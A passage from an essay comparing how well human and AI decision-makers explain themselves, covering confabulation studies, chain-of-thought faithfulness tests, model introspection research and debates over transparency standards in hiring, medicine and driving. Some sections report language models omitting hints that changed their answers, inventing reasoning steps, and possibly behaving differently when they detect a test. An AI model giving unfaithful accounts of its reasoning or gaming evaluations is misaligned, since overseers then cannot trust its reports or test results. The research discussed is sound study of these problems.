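where a₁ to a₉ are the option's scores on the attributes, such as size or traffic. The researchers estimated each person's weights from the choices, allowing for people who used a simpler rule, such as considering only size. They then compared the estimates with the weights that people reported. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. The average was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82.

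Participants might have inferred their weights from their own choices, as an outsider could. To test this, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses. The participants' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights for homes as the observers' guesses did, and five times as much for films. A group of 147 decision scientists had also underestimated the participants, predicting an average correlation of only 0.44 for homes.

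Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others. The task also favoured self-knowledge, because the attributes were listed in a labelled table and participants had instructions to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues caution that in choices about other people, participants may be motivated not to know their biases, or not to reveal them.

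These findings are compatible with the stocking experiment. Shoppers missed an influence that few people would suspect, while people choosing a home could report what they had deliberately weighed. A recruiter can probably say whether she values experience more than a degree. She is less likely to notice that she favours the last person she interviews, or that a candidate's accent lowered their score. Her explanations are therefore weakest on the kind of hidden influence that most worries critics of AI.

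### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

Observers also overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made* (Young, 2022) summarises experiments on this by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues. Online participants read that either a human expert or an algorithm would evaluate a defendant's risk of reoffending, a brain or body scan, or a job applicant's video interview. In all three scenarios, participants thought they understood the process better when a human made the decision.

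A separate group first had to explain how the expert or algorithm would reach the decision, which tends to expose gaps in understanding. This group reported understanding both less well, but the drop was larger for the human expert, and in some cases the difference between human and algorithm disappeared.

Bonezzi's team suggests that people project their own way of thinking onto other people more than onto algorithms. In support, participants claimed to understand an expert better, but not an algorithm, after being told that non-experts could easily assess a defendant's risk. Participants also claimed to understand a radiologist less after reflecting on how they differed from the radiologist, while similar reflection about an algorithm made no difference.

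The experiments measured how well participants felt they understood a decision, not whether they could explain or predict real decisions. They weaken the argument that recruiters are transparent just because their decisions seem familiar, but they do not prove the team's claim that human experts are often as much of a black box as algorithms. People who project their own reasoning onto a radiologist can also be correct, since a radiologist may well think like other people in some respects.

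### Whether written reasoning names what changed the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It reads like a person explaining their own thinking, and researchers can test it in a similar way.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test that requires no access to the network's internals. The tester gives a model the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" and asks a question about Jordan. The model answers and explains that staying late seems generous. The tester then adds "secretly" before "stayed late". The model fails if its answer changes but its explanation doesn't mention the secrecy, or if its explanation credits the added word when the answer hasn't changed.

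This reasoning assumes that the model would otherwise have repeated its first answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same input can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. A careful tester therefore runs both versions many times and compares how often each answer occurs. As with the stockings, the result is a set of frequencies, which may not show what caused any single answer.

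In a popular version of the test, researchers put a hint in an exam question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. In one study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that seemed to arrive at 4, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit.

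The review also describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model's explanation was that it used the method taught in schools, adding digit by digit and carrying. Its internals showed that it had also used something like a memorised table of approximate sums. Like the students who said they liked the Tide box, the model gave a standard explanation that left out part of the cause.

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025 on questions with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When asked afterward whether they had noticed a hint, the models answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that models see such information but choose not to report it.

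The data do not support such a strong conclusion. The 20.7% covers every trial with a hint, including those in which the model ignored it, and an explanation that leaves out a hint that had no effect may be faithful. The hint was also still in the conversation when the model received the follow-up question, so the model could have found it by rereading. Instructing models to report hints raised the disclosure rate to 100%, but in a control test, models with that instruction also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none.

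Some results are more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model tested helped others predict that model's behaviour. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations unrelated to how a model decides would be unlikely to help that much. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task. A hint can remove that need by supplying an answer, so hint tests may show written reasoning at its least faithful.

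Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of the two pieces of reasoning must be wrong, and the contradiction suggests that something the model did not mention, such as a tendency to say yes, is driving the answers.

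### Models that report their own decision weights

A model that doesn't mention an influence spontaneously may still be able to report it when asked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) adapted the method of weights and choices to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They trained the models to choose products on behalf of 100 characters, each with random preferences about five attributes of a product. One character, Macbeth, was shopping for a condo and was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The training examples included his choices but not the weights he gave the attributes.

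The researchers then estimated the weights from new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the models to report them. The reported and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without the training that instilled the weights, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about what people want in a condo does not explain the result. A second round of training, on examples of correct reports, raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters whose weights were not among those examples. For preferences that the researchers had not instilled, it raised them from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model.

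Plunkett and colleagues consider the trained models about as accurate as people. They give the highest known correlation for people as 0.80, although one of the human studies found 0.86. The comparison is only rough. The models needed special training in reporting, which the people did not have. The people could also remember the choices they had just made, while the models could not. Finally, the human figures are averages of one correlation per person, whereas the models' figures pool all the characters.

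A model can report its preferences accurately without inspecting its own workings, because training might have instilled both the preference and the matching report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence within the network. Early in training, one of their models already chose well, but the correlation between its reported preferences and its choices was only 0.25. The correlation later reached 0.83, although the model had received no training in reporting.

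The team then built 32 pairs of models that made similarly good choices, with one faithful and one unfaithful reporter in each pair. In the faithful models, choosing and reporting depended on more similar parts of the network. On a measure where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34, against 0.08 in the unfaithful models. Researchers might one day use such a measure to identify unfaithful reports without checking them against behaviour, but so far it has worked only in a narrow, artificial setting.

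Models do much worse at reporting changes to their own computation. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internals of eight freely downloadable models, all far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and asked them whether anything had changed. Control runs asked the same question with no alteration. The models' answers were no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.5007. Yet in the two models tested this way, a simple statistical classifier could detect the change from the same internals in 95.8% and 75% of cases, so the information was present in the network but did not reach the answer. After special training, a model could report such changes almost perfectly.

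This failure is not evidence that people would do better. As Ferrara notes, an experimenter cannot set a specific internal representation in a person and then ask about it, so there is no human baseline.

Self-reports can also change with the wording around them. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four leading models of 2025 an impossible task and had them rate their strain from 1 to 7 at every step. One available tool was described as clearing "processing strain", although it did nothing for the task. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. The cause is clear because the task remained impossible in all 200 runs and the description alone was enough to produce the drop.

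The ratings are therefore poor evidence of progress on the task. They may still be faithful, because the description could have changed some internal state that the ratings tracked, as Szeider acknowledges. Similarly, a patient who reports feeling calmer after a sugar pill may be describing the feeling accurately.

### What testers can do to a model but not to a person

A tester can give a model the same application a thousand times and change only the name, but a recruiter who has rejected an applicant cannot judge the same application afresh, because she remembers it. Researchers who want to test people this way usually have to spread the different versions over many decision-makers, as the résumé study did, so they learn about the group rather than about any one person. They can estimate how much weight one person gives each factor from a hundred similar choices, but few real decisions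 are part of such a series.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a difference between models and people to reduce bias. A model that has biasing information about a user cannot reliably work out what it would have decided without that information. People have a similar problem, which is why a judge may struggle to disregard inadmissible evidence. But a model can send the question, without the biasing information, to a fresh copy of itself and see what the copy decides, while a judge cannot consult a version of themselves who never heard the evidence.

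Engineers can also look for causes inside the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", a pattern of internal activity associated with Texas appeared. When the researchers replaced this pattern with one associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step about Texas, because changing the pattern changed the answer as predicted.

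The researchers needed a lot of human effort for each question, as well as a second network trained to imitate the first with more readable parts. What they learn from the second network applies to the first only as far as the imitation is accurate, although testing the change on the original model helps guard against errors.

A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, is meant to save effort by translating a model's internal activity into English. One network describes the activity in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not check whether the description is true. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity. Šekrst and Geld object that a description may identify a pattern without correctly explaining what the pattern does.

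The tool can still provide useful leads. Its descriptions suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, and researchers traced the behaviour to faulty training data. Anthropic, which developed the tool, looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and confirms findings by other methods. However, *Would this change your answer?* reports no improvement from interpretability tools in its evaluation of explanations for Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

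Interpretability tools can establish some causes in selected cases, but they do not yet routinely explain why a model rejected a particular applicant. Changing the input and running the model again takes less work, and anyone who can submit test cases can do it.

### Where people and models are alike

People and models are most alike in their stated reasons. Both give fluent explanations that may omit what changed the decision, and the wording does not show whether an explanation is faithful. Without special training, people did better than models at reporting how much each factor weighed in their decisions, but the experiments differ too much to support a ranking. "People confabulate too" is therefore a good reply to a critic who believes a recruiter's explanation but dismisses a model's solely because it might be unfaithful. The reply gives no reason to trust the model's explanation, and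 it does not settle whether equally doubtful explanations deserve equal treatment.

Testers can inspect a model's mechanism more fully than a person's, at least when the model's owner gives them access. This doesn't help an applicant who is rejected without an explanation.

It is easier to test which factors affected a model's decision than which affected a person's. If a tester removes the employment gap from a job application and the model's answer reliably changes, the gap made a difference, however the model explains its answer. No equally direct test exists for one recruiter's judgement of one applicant.

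The evidence doesn't show whether the future behaviour of people or of AI systems is easier to predict. People can be poor at predicting even their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson recount research by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who found that bystanders are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. People who heard about the experiments predicted that the presence of others would make no difference to anyone, including themselves. A model's behaviour on thousands of test cases may predict its future behaviour better than people predict their own, but only while the model and the kind of case stay the same. Anyone who claims that a hiring tool is more predictable than recruiters needs records of both doing the same work.

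The manager had a fair point about stated reasons in replying that recruiters cannot explain their interview scores either. But the employee can now ask for the tool to score the same interviews again with only the applicants' names changed, a test that recruiters cannot provide. If the vendor refuses, the firm loses the main way in which the tool could be less opaque than its recruiters.

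## Deciding whether equal opacity calls for equal standards

If a recruiter and a screening tool explain their decisions equally badly, it seems unfair to ask more of the tool. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019), an influential defence of the human comparison, concludes that it usually is unfair. The paper accepts that people should have a right to an explanation when an algorithm decides about them, but objects to demands that the explanation expose the system's inner workings, since nobody asks that of a judge or a loan officer. It criticises, for example, a House of Lords committee's 2018 position that an AI system should not make decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of them, even if this requirement delays the use of neural networks.

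### The argument from practical reasons

The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining and predicting behaviour. Someone who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance asks what each part is for and how the parts work together, as a mechanic does with a diagram of a chainsaw. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent and works out what it will do from its beliefs and aims. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, repeats Dennett's example of a chess computer. An opponent who assumes that the computer knows the rules and wants to win can rank its 20 or 30 legal moves and expect one of the best four, without knowing anything about the program.

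People normally explain one another's decisions from the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues imagine Mary, who stays home on a Saturday night because she spent too much the week before and is saving for a house. An account of her neurons would be far longer and no use to a friend who wondered why she didn't come out. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. When people justify a decision, they cite a few beliefs and aims, and listeners normally accept this as enough.
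2. Those reasons do not reveal the mental processes behind the decision, and often misdescribe them.
3. How much explanation a decision needs depends on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine makes it.
4. AI systems can give explanations of the same kind.
5. Therefore, to require AI systems to reveal their inner workings as well is a double standard.

Confabulation experiments are part of the evidence that the reasons people give can be wrong. Zerilli and colleagues add that even judges, who must give reasons, have wide discretion that higher courts seldom disturb, and may settle on a fair outcome before looking for a precedent. To show that software can match such explanations, they cite sample explanations of a car insurance quote. One lists how strongly the customer's age, experience and night driving affected the result. According to another, she would have qualified for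 the cheapest rate if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

Much of the dispute concerns the claim that standards should follow the stakes alone. One objection is that a single algorithm may make decisions about millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that higher stakes call for closer scrutiny whether a court or an algorithm is deciding. They allow an exception if AI could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, in which case regulators could reasonably hold it to that higher level.

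Whether AI can give the same kind of explanation as people depends partly on whether its explanations predict its behavior. Mary's explanation lets her friend predict that she will turn down an expensive dinner next week. A fluent reason that predicts nothing would only imitate an explanation. Zerilli later argued that an AI system's explanation should resemble an account of beliefs and aims, and should predict the system's decisions at least as well as people's explanations predict theirs. Zerilli also accepts that some cases call for deeper explanations.

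Some philosophers ask for less than this. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) distinguishes motivating reasons, which the decision-maker acted on, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the decision. It argues that people can trust a model whose decisions have good normative reasons, even if nobody can explain how the model reached them. Muralidharan and Savulescu similarly hold that justifiability serves fairness and the ability to contest decisions better than transparency does.

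Good reasons for a decision can show that it was sensible without showing that it was fair. If an applicant's debts far exceed her income, a bank has good reason to refuse her a loan, whatever went on inside its software. But if the same bank lends to white applicants with equally large debts, she has a legitimate complaint, even though her debts still justify a refusal. To establish that complaint, somebody must find out why the bank treated her differently.

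### A faulty sensor and an unreadable network

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who defend a double standard, reply to Zerilli and colleagues with the example of a plane crash. A Lion Air Boeing 737 Max 8 crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its stabilising software relied heavily on one sensor to measure the plane's angle. The sensor malfunctioned, and the software pushed the nose down. Perspicuous Computing (2021) reports that this was one of two new planes of the same model that crashed in a very similar way within six months.

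From the intentional stance, the software "believed" that the nose was too high and acted to lower it. That description fits the dive, but it leaves out the mistake of giving a single sensor so much influence. Engineers have to examine the design to find such a mistake and prevent another crash.

Zerilli and colleagues could answer that their argument concerns what is owed to a woman who failed to get a loan, and that crash investigators need something different. They could add that people also get design-level explanations when something is wrong with them. Günther and Kasirzadeh discuss this possibility themselves, with the example of a patient who has coprolalia, a neurological symptom that makes people swear involuntarily. Doctors explain the swearing by the disorder, not by a wish to insult anyone. If faults call for design-level explanations in both people and machines, the standard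 is the same for both.

Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that the same standard can require more of machines in practice. Both sides agree that important decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably possible, and programs are usually easier to inspect and change than brains. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, but do not develop, the point that people may have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive examination. It may therefore be easy to require a plane to be transparent in ways that would be impossible or wrong to require of its pilot.

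This is a good argument for requiring manufacturers to keep design documents and records of failures, but a weaker one for requiring neural networks to be readable. An engineer could state the flaw in the 737 Max's software in one sentence, but it may be impossible to state a flaw in a network with millions of weights that briefly.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) uses the same difference in cost to support a more practical demand. If an algorithm gives someone a score of 0.73 and the threshold is 0.80, a tester can find out exactly which changes to the input would have raised the score to the threshold. The paper therefore argues for rights to test a system's behaviour, which would not oblige the company to disclose its internals. It also argues that people need these rights because they cannot cross-examine an algorithm as they can a human decision-maker. A lawyer can now question a language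 model, but would still need the tests because the model's answers may not reflect how it reached its decision.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that people are more responsible for an algorithm's decisions than for another person's, because they can design algorithms as they like. Medical schools and employers shape people too, but they cannot reset a recruiter's habits overnight. Greater control does bring greater responsibility, but the direct result is a duty to test and repair the system, and transparency matters only so far as it helps with that. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that the presumption in favour of a higher standard can give way, for example if it would keep a powerful but opaque system from producing a breakthrough.

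Their other main argument is that some networks have no reasons that anyone could state in human terms. They imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures, each made up of 1,200 numbers. Deep inside, it might combine several of these numbers into a quantity such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

and rely heavily on the result. The quantity does not correspond to a tail, an ear or anything else with a name. It may be true that the network would have detected a dog if the second pixel had been blue. But the same change may make no difference to the next picture, so it is little help in predicting what the network will do. On Dennett's own account, people may attribute a belief to a system only if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for such a network only design-level explanations remain.

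But for this network, the design-level explanation is the formula, which nobody understands either. The argument shows that reasons in human terms may be unavailable, but it doesn't show that anything better is available. People are also poor at saying what makes a dog look like a dog, but this doesn't matter because others can see whether they have identified one correctly.

Not being able to name the features a network uses matters more when its answers are hard to check. If a network scores job interviews directly from video, an applicant cannot tell whether her score reflects what she said or how her room was lit, and the recording does not show whether she would be good at the job. A firm that cannot find out by testing what the scores reflect should use a system with inputs that people can name, or no system at all.

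### What is hidden in people and what is hidden in AI

Hill grants that AI may be as transparent as people, but illustrates its hidden dangers with the fear of some writers on AI risk, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that an AI system might carry out its instructions in a catastrophic way, for example by turning the universe into paper clips. Unlike a human brain, an AI system might hide something that would lead to that choice, and its plausible explanations would then help conceal the danger. Hill's less remote example is that an opaque system may discriminate in new ways that nobody has learned to look for.

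Hill's general claim is that what is hidden in people is more "stable, uniform, and safe" than what is hidden in AI. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, whereas AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and serve different goals. The claim is not a prejudice in favour of humans, because Hill would also refuse to entrust decisions to new kinds of people who were as varied as AI systems, changed as quickly and might be as indifferent to human concerns.

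The claim is easiest to accept for reflexes. Nearly everyone ducks when someone swings a bat at their eyes, which is one of the examples Hill discusses. People vary much more in the judgements that firms and courts use AI for. People are also not reliably safe. In 1994 large numbers of ordinary Rwandans joined in killing their neighbours. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who had hidden his illness from his employer deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

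Hill could reply that the claim is comparative, and that people know what to fear from one another. Constitutions divide power because rulers abuse it, and banks require two signatures because employees steal. These precautions often fail, but they address familiar dangers, whereas a new kind of system may fail in ways nobody has prepared for. This narrower version of the objection relies on long experience of how people go wrong, and no longer on human decency.

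"AI" is also too broad a category for the comparison. A hospital buys a particular product, and one fixed version of it may be more stable and uniform than the hospital's staff. A mammography tool that can only give a score from 1 to 10 cannot carry out the paper-clip scenario. It may miss cancers that any radiologist would find, but a trial can measure how often. Hill's objection is stronger against a system that can take many kinds of action with little supervision, such as an agent with access to a company's bank accounts.

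What track record would meet the objection? Hill suggests that the difference might disappear if there were one kind of opaque AI that changed as slowly as people do, and if long observation had shown it to be as predictable. Statistics can make part of this more precise. Suppose a system has handled n independent cases without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is

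(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no failures in n cases falls to 5% when the failure rate is about 3/n, so a higher rate would be hard to reconcile with a clean record. After 3,000 cases without a failure, one can be fairly confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 cases. Showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million cases without a failure.

The calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that the system stays the same. A major update weakens the old evidence, and if a system behaves differently whenever it detects a test, its test results may provide almost no evidence of how it will behave in use.

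Examiners judge a new doctor on a small sample of her work, not three million cases, because they assume that in most other respects she is like other people. They do not check, for instance, whether she would poison a patient who asked her to end all his symptoms. This similarity between humans lets people trust one another on little evidence. AI systems lack it, so trusting them requires more evidence. Gathering enough is feasible for a tool that does one job, but much harder for a general-purpose agent whose rarest failures may be its worst. That difficulty is a reason to want to examine how the agent works internally as well as test it.

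### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that explaining a decision can change how people decide later. Suppose a recruiter turns down an applicant because of his accent but sincerely says that he lacked experience. Her explanation is a confabulation, but if she then hires someone with even less experience, her colleagues may accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she has to take experience seriously from now on, so her explanation may become true of her next decision even though it was false of this one. Peters calls this the regulative function of giving reasons.

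Some evidence supports this. Peters cites a follow-up to the choice-blindness experiments in which people chose again between the same two faces. Those who had defended a face they had not chosen went on to pick it. In another experiment, researchers misled participants about which side of a political question they had taken. Many accepted the false answer as their own, and the change in their views lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the false answer.

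Peters compares this with a common arrangement in which one program explains the decisions of another. LIME, for example, makes small changes to an input, records how the other program's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. It might explain a diagnosis as "sneeze, headache, no fatigue, so flu". This process does not affect the system that made the diagnosis.

Suppose a system that predicts reoffending relies on ethnicity, and the program that explains its predictions names age instead because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. Meanwhile, people may trust it more than they should, because they are used to explanations that commit the speaker to something.

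Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent for this reason, and knew of no study that had compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict decisions. Peters also infers from the rarity of complaints about inconsistency that people mostly act consistently with the reasons they give. This is weak evidence, because a rejected applicant hears about only one decision and cannot know whether the recruiter overlooked the same shortcoming in someone else. The inference is safer for judges and doctors, whose colleagues see many of their reasons, and Peters expects the effect to be strongest in such fields. Even there, a person who sticks to a bad reason is predictable but still wrong, and the recruiter's later consistency does not help the man she rejected for his accent.

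Could an AI system's explanations come to play the same role? When a language model makes several decisions in one conversation, its reasons for the earlier decisions remain in the text it is working from and may influence the later ones. That influence normally ends with the conversation unless the operator stores the reasons.

Training might go further. Plunkett and colleagues used training to bring models' reports into line with their choices. To produce the reverse effect, which Peters describes, a developer would have to reward choices that agree with an earlier report. The model might then learn to give reasons so vague that no later choice could contradict them.

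A simpler option is for a firm to adopt a policy of treating the reasons its screening tool gives as its own commitments. If the tool's explanation for rejecting an applicant is that they needed two years' experience, the firm can resubmit the application with two years added and see whether the result changes. It can also check whether any successful applicants had less. If the results don't match the explanation, a person reconsiders the application and the developer investigates the tool.

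Peters warns that if the explanations fully controlled the decisions, the more complex system would be redundant and its extra accuracy would disappear. But the firm does not need the explanations to control the decisions fully. It can forbid the tool from using a few factors and require it to use a few others, as it does with recruiters. The firm, rather than the tool, would then be committed to those rules, and the applicant could hold the firm to them. Peters compares a single person with a single system and does not discuss combinations of a firm and its tool.

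Peters also defends expert judgements that the expert can't explain. An experienced doctor may be certain of a diagnosis but no longer able to say why. Her intuition may still come from rules that she once learned consciously and that her profession had examined, whereas a network's hidden patterns come from correlations in data. Peters grants that people can absorb prejudices in the same way as sound rules, so the origin of an intuition is a reason to trust it only when the training was good.

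### Accuracy before explanation in medicine

Medical training may offer less of this assurance than it seems to. In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that doctors routinely rely on treatments that nobody can explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood remains uncertain after half a century of use. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the relevant causes, but medical theory is far less complete, and it has done harm when doctors trusted it too much. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials disproved it.

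London concludes that accuracy matters more than explanation in such fields. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because its reasoning is easier to follow, some patients will suffer missed diagnoses or needless tests. He considers a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for these harms.

*The Allure of Simplicity* describes London's view as a consistency argument that AI should meet the same evidential standards as other medical interventions. The argument compares AI mainly with drugs and tests, and the comparison with doctors only supports it. The standard is demanding, since London wants trials that compare the system with standard care, and permission to use it only for tasks on which researchers have validated it. A vendor who cites London to avoid explaining a product must therefore be able to produce those trials.

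A well-known test of the argument is a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk. Using the ratings to decide who could go home would have endangered these patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate but more readable model, in which they could adjust the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network was correct about patients who receive standard care, and that the error would be to use it for a decision for which nobody had validated it.

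This is true, but somebody has to notice that the new use differs from the old one. A doctor can spot the odd weight for asthma in a readable model before any patient is at risk, while a trial might reveal it only after patients were harmed.

Explanations may also affect how well doctors use a system. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge of lethal prejudice partly by noting that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and an accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even explanations that only approximate a system's reasoning can make the doctors who use it more accurate. Holm (2023) defends the stronger view that doctors must have access to an explanation of why the system produced its output. A trial can at least measure the benefit to patients, by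 giving some doctors the output alone and others the output with an explanation.

In *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) defend relative explainability, which compares AI with other ways of making the same decision. They reject absolute explainability, the view that AI must be explainable whatever the alternative is like. Their argument starts from how doctors decide in practice. Busy doctors seldom reason through every possible cause and instead use heuristics, or rules of thumb, which save time and are accurate enough. An AI system should therefore not have to match an ideal diagnosis that doctors rarely, if ever, carry out.

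Yet Kempt and colleagues accept a higher standard for AI. They argue that this is not a double standard, because it rests on a relevant difference. A doctor chooses to use a heuristic, can explain why, and can order more tests if she doubts the result, so she can take responsibility for the outcome. If an AI system supplies the information she starts from, she may have no such choice, and it would be unfair to blame her for errors she had no way to detect.

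They would apply most of it before a system reaches the clinic. As with drugs, regulators would certify the system on its tested accuracy and reliability, and they should expect it to outperform people. Doctors and patients would then receive information they can use, much like the leaflet in a packet of pills.

The comparison with drugs has limits. Kempt and colleagues mention eye-scanning software that had passed laboratory tests but had problems in practice, where even indoor lighting can affect the results. A certificate may therefore need checking against local conditions. Doctors can also keep their choice when AI is used. In the MASAI trial a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the case for a higher standard is weaker there than in a clinic where a score alone determines who sees a doctor.

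Relative standards are also risky because a clinic could use the absence of a specialist to excuse almost any software. *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare* (Kempt, Freyer and Nagel, 2022) examines the tendency to lower standards in particular settings and defends a standard that is relative to local conditions but still ambitious.

### Where a higher standard is justified

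Some differences between AI and human decision-makers justify asking more of AI, but they hold only in some settings, and each supports a different demand. Being a machine is not in itself a relevant difference, and neither is the number of weights a model has.

| Relevant difference | Where it holds | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Testing or inspecting the system costs little and invades nobody's privacy | Important decisions by software that its owner can rerun | Access for testers, and design records after a failure |
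| Its possible failures are unfamiliar | Systems that act with wide freedom or change often | A longer track record, limits on what the system can do, and research into its mechanism |
| Its stated reasons commit nobody | Repeated decisions about people, as in hiring and lending | An operator who adopts the reasons and checks later decisions against them |
| Its users cannot detect or override its errors | Clinics and offices where staff must rely on a score | Certification before use, and a real power to override |

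Only one of these demands is about how the system works internally. Zerilli and colleagues are therefore largely right that a rejected applicant does not need an explanation of a network's internals, but they would be wrong to conclude that she should settle for what a recruiter would tell her.

Equal standards are often enough when other people can check a result for themselves. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that scientists can trust research that uses AI without full transparency, and accuses a critic of overlooking similarities between human and AI opacity. This is compatible with Peters's earlier defence of human reasons. If a system produces a mathematical proof, mathematicians can check every step, however the system found it, so they do not need its reasons to bind its future conduct.

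A parole decision is different, because nobody can check it when the board makes it, and the prisoner has a claim on the board. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they make decisions about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates those duties. Suppose a parole board relies on a risk score without knowing whether it reflects the prisoner's conduct or his postcode. The board may be failing to consider him properly even if the score is accurate on average. A board that relies on gut feeling may fail him in the same way. The duty therefore doesn't set a higher standard for AI, though opaque software can make it harder to fulfil.

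*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) suggests a reasonable measure of how much explanation such a board needs. People generally want some justification from one another, not full transparency, and they now need AI to provide enough information for its users to explain the decisions they base on it. The board members must be able to tell the prisoner what the score measures, how often it is wrong about people like him, and why they relied on it in his case, but they don't have to know how the network computes it.

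## Comparing error rates and kinds of error

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. A claim that AI makes fewer mistakes than people can be wrong because of a flaw in either number. Even if the claim is correct, AI may still do more harm, because some mistakes are worse than others and some are harder to catch.

### What a fair comparison of rates needs

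A comparison of error rates should use the same cases, the same definition of an error, and the same unit of exposure, such as miles driven or scans read, for AI and humans. It should also count serious errors separately from trivial ones and include enough cases to distinguish a real difference from chance.

Severity can reverse a result. In an invented example, a clerk who processes 10,000 invoices makes 100 small mistakes that cost £10 each and one large mistake that costs £1,000. Software makes 40 small mistakes and four large ones. If r is the number of errors of each kind and s is the cost of one such error, the total harm is

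H = r₁s₁ + r₂s₂

If a clerk makes 100 errors that cost £10 each and one that costs £1,000, the total is £2,000. If the software makes 40 of the £10 errors and four of the £1,000 errors, the total is £4,400. The software makes fewer than half as many errors but does more than twice the damage.

People often disagree about how much weight to give each kind of error, especially when the harms are injuries and deaths. This disagreement doesn't affect the comparison if either the AI or the humans make fewer errors at every level of severity, because the side with fewer errors then does less harm whatever the weights.

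### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes its mileage and its crashes, sorted by severity, so outsiders can check whether its comparison with human drivers meets these conditions. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
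|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

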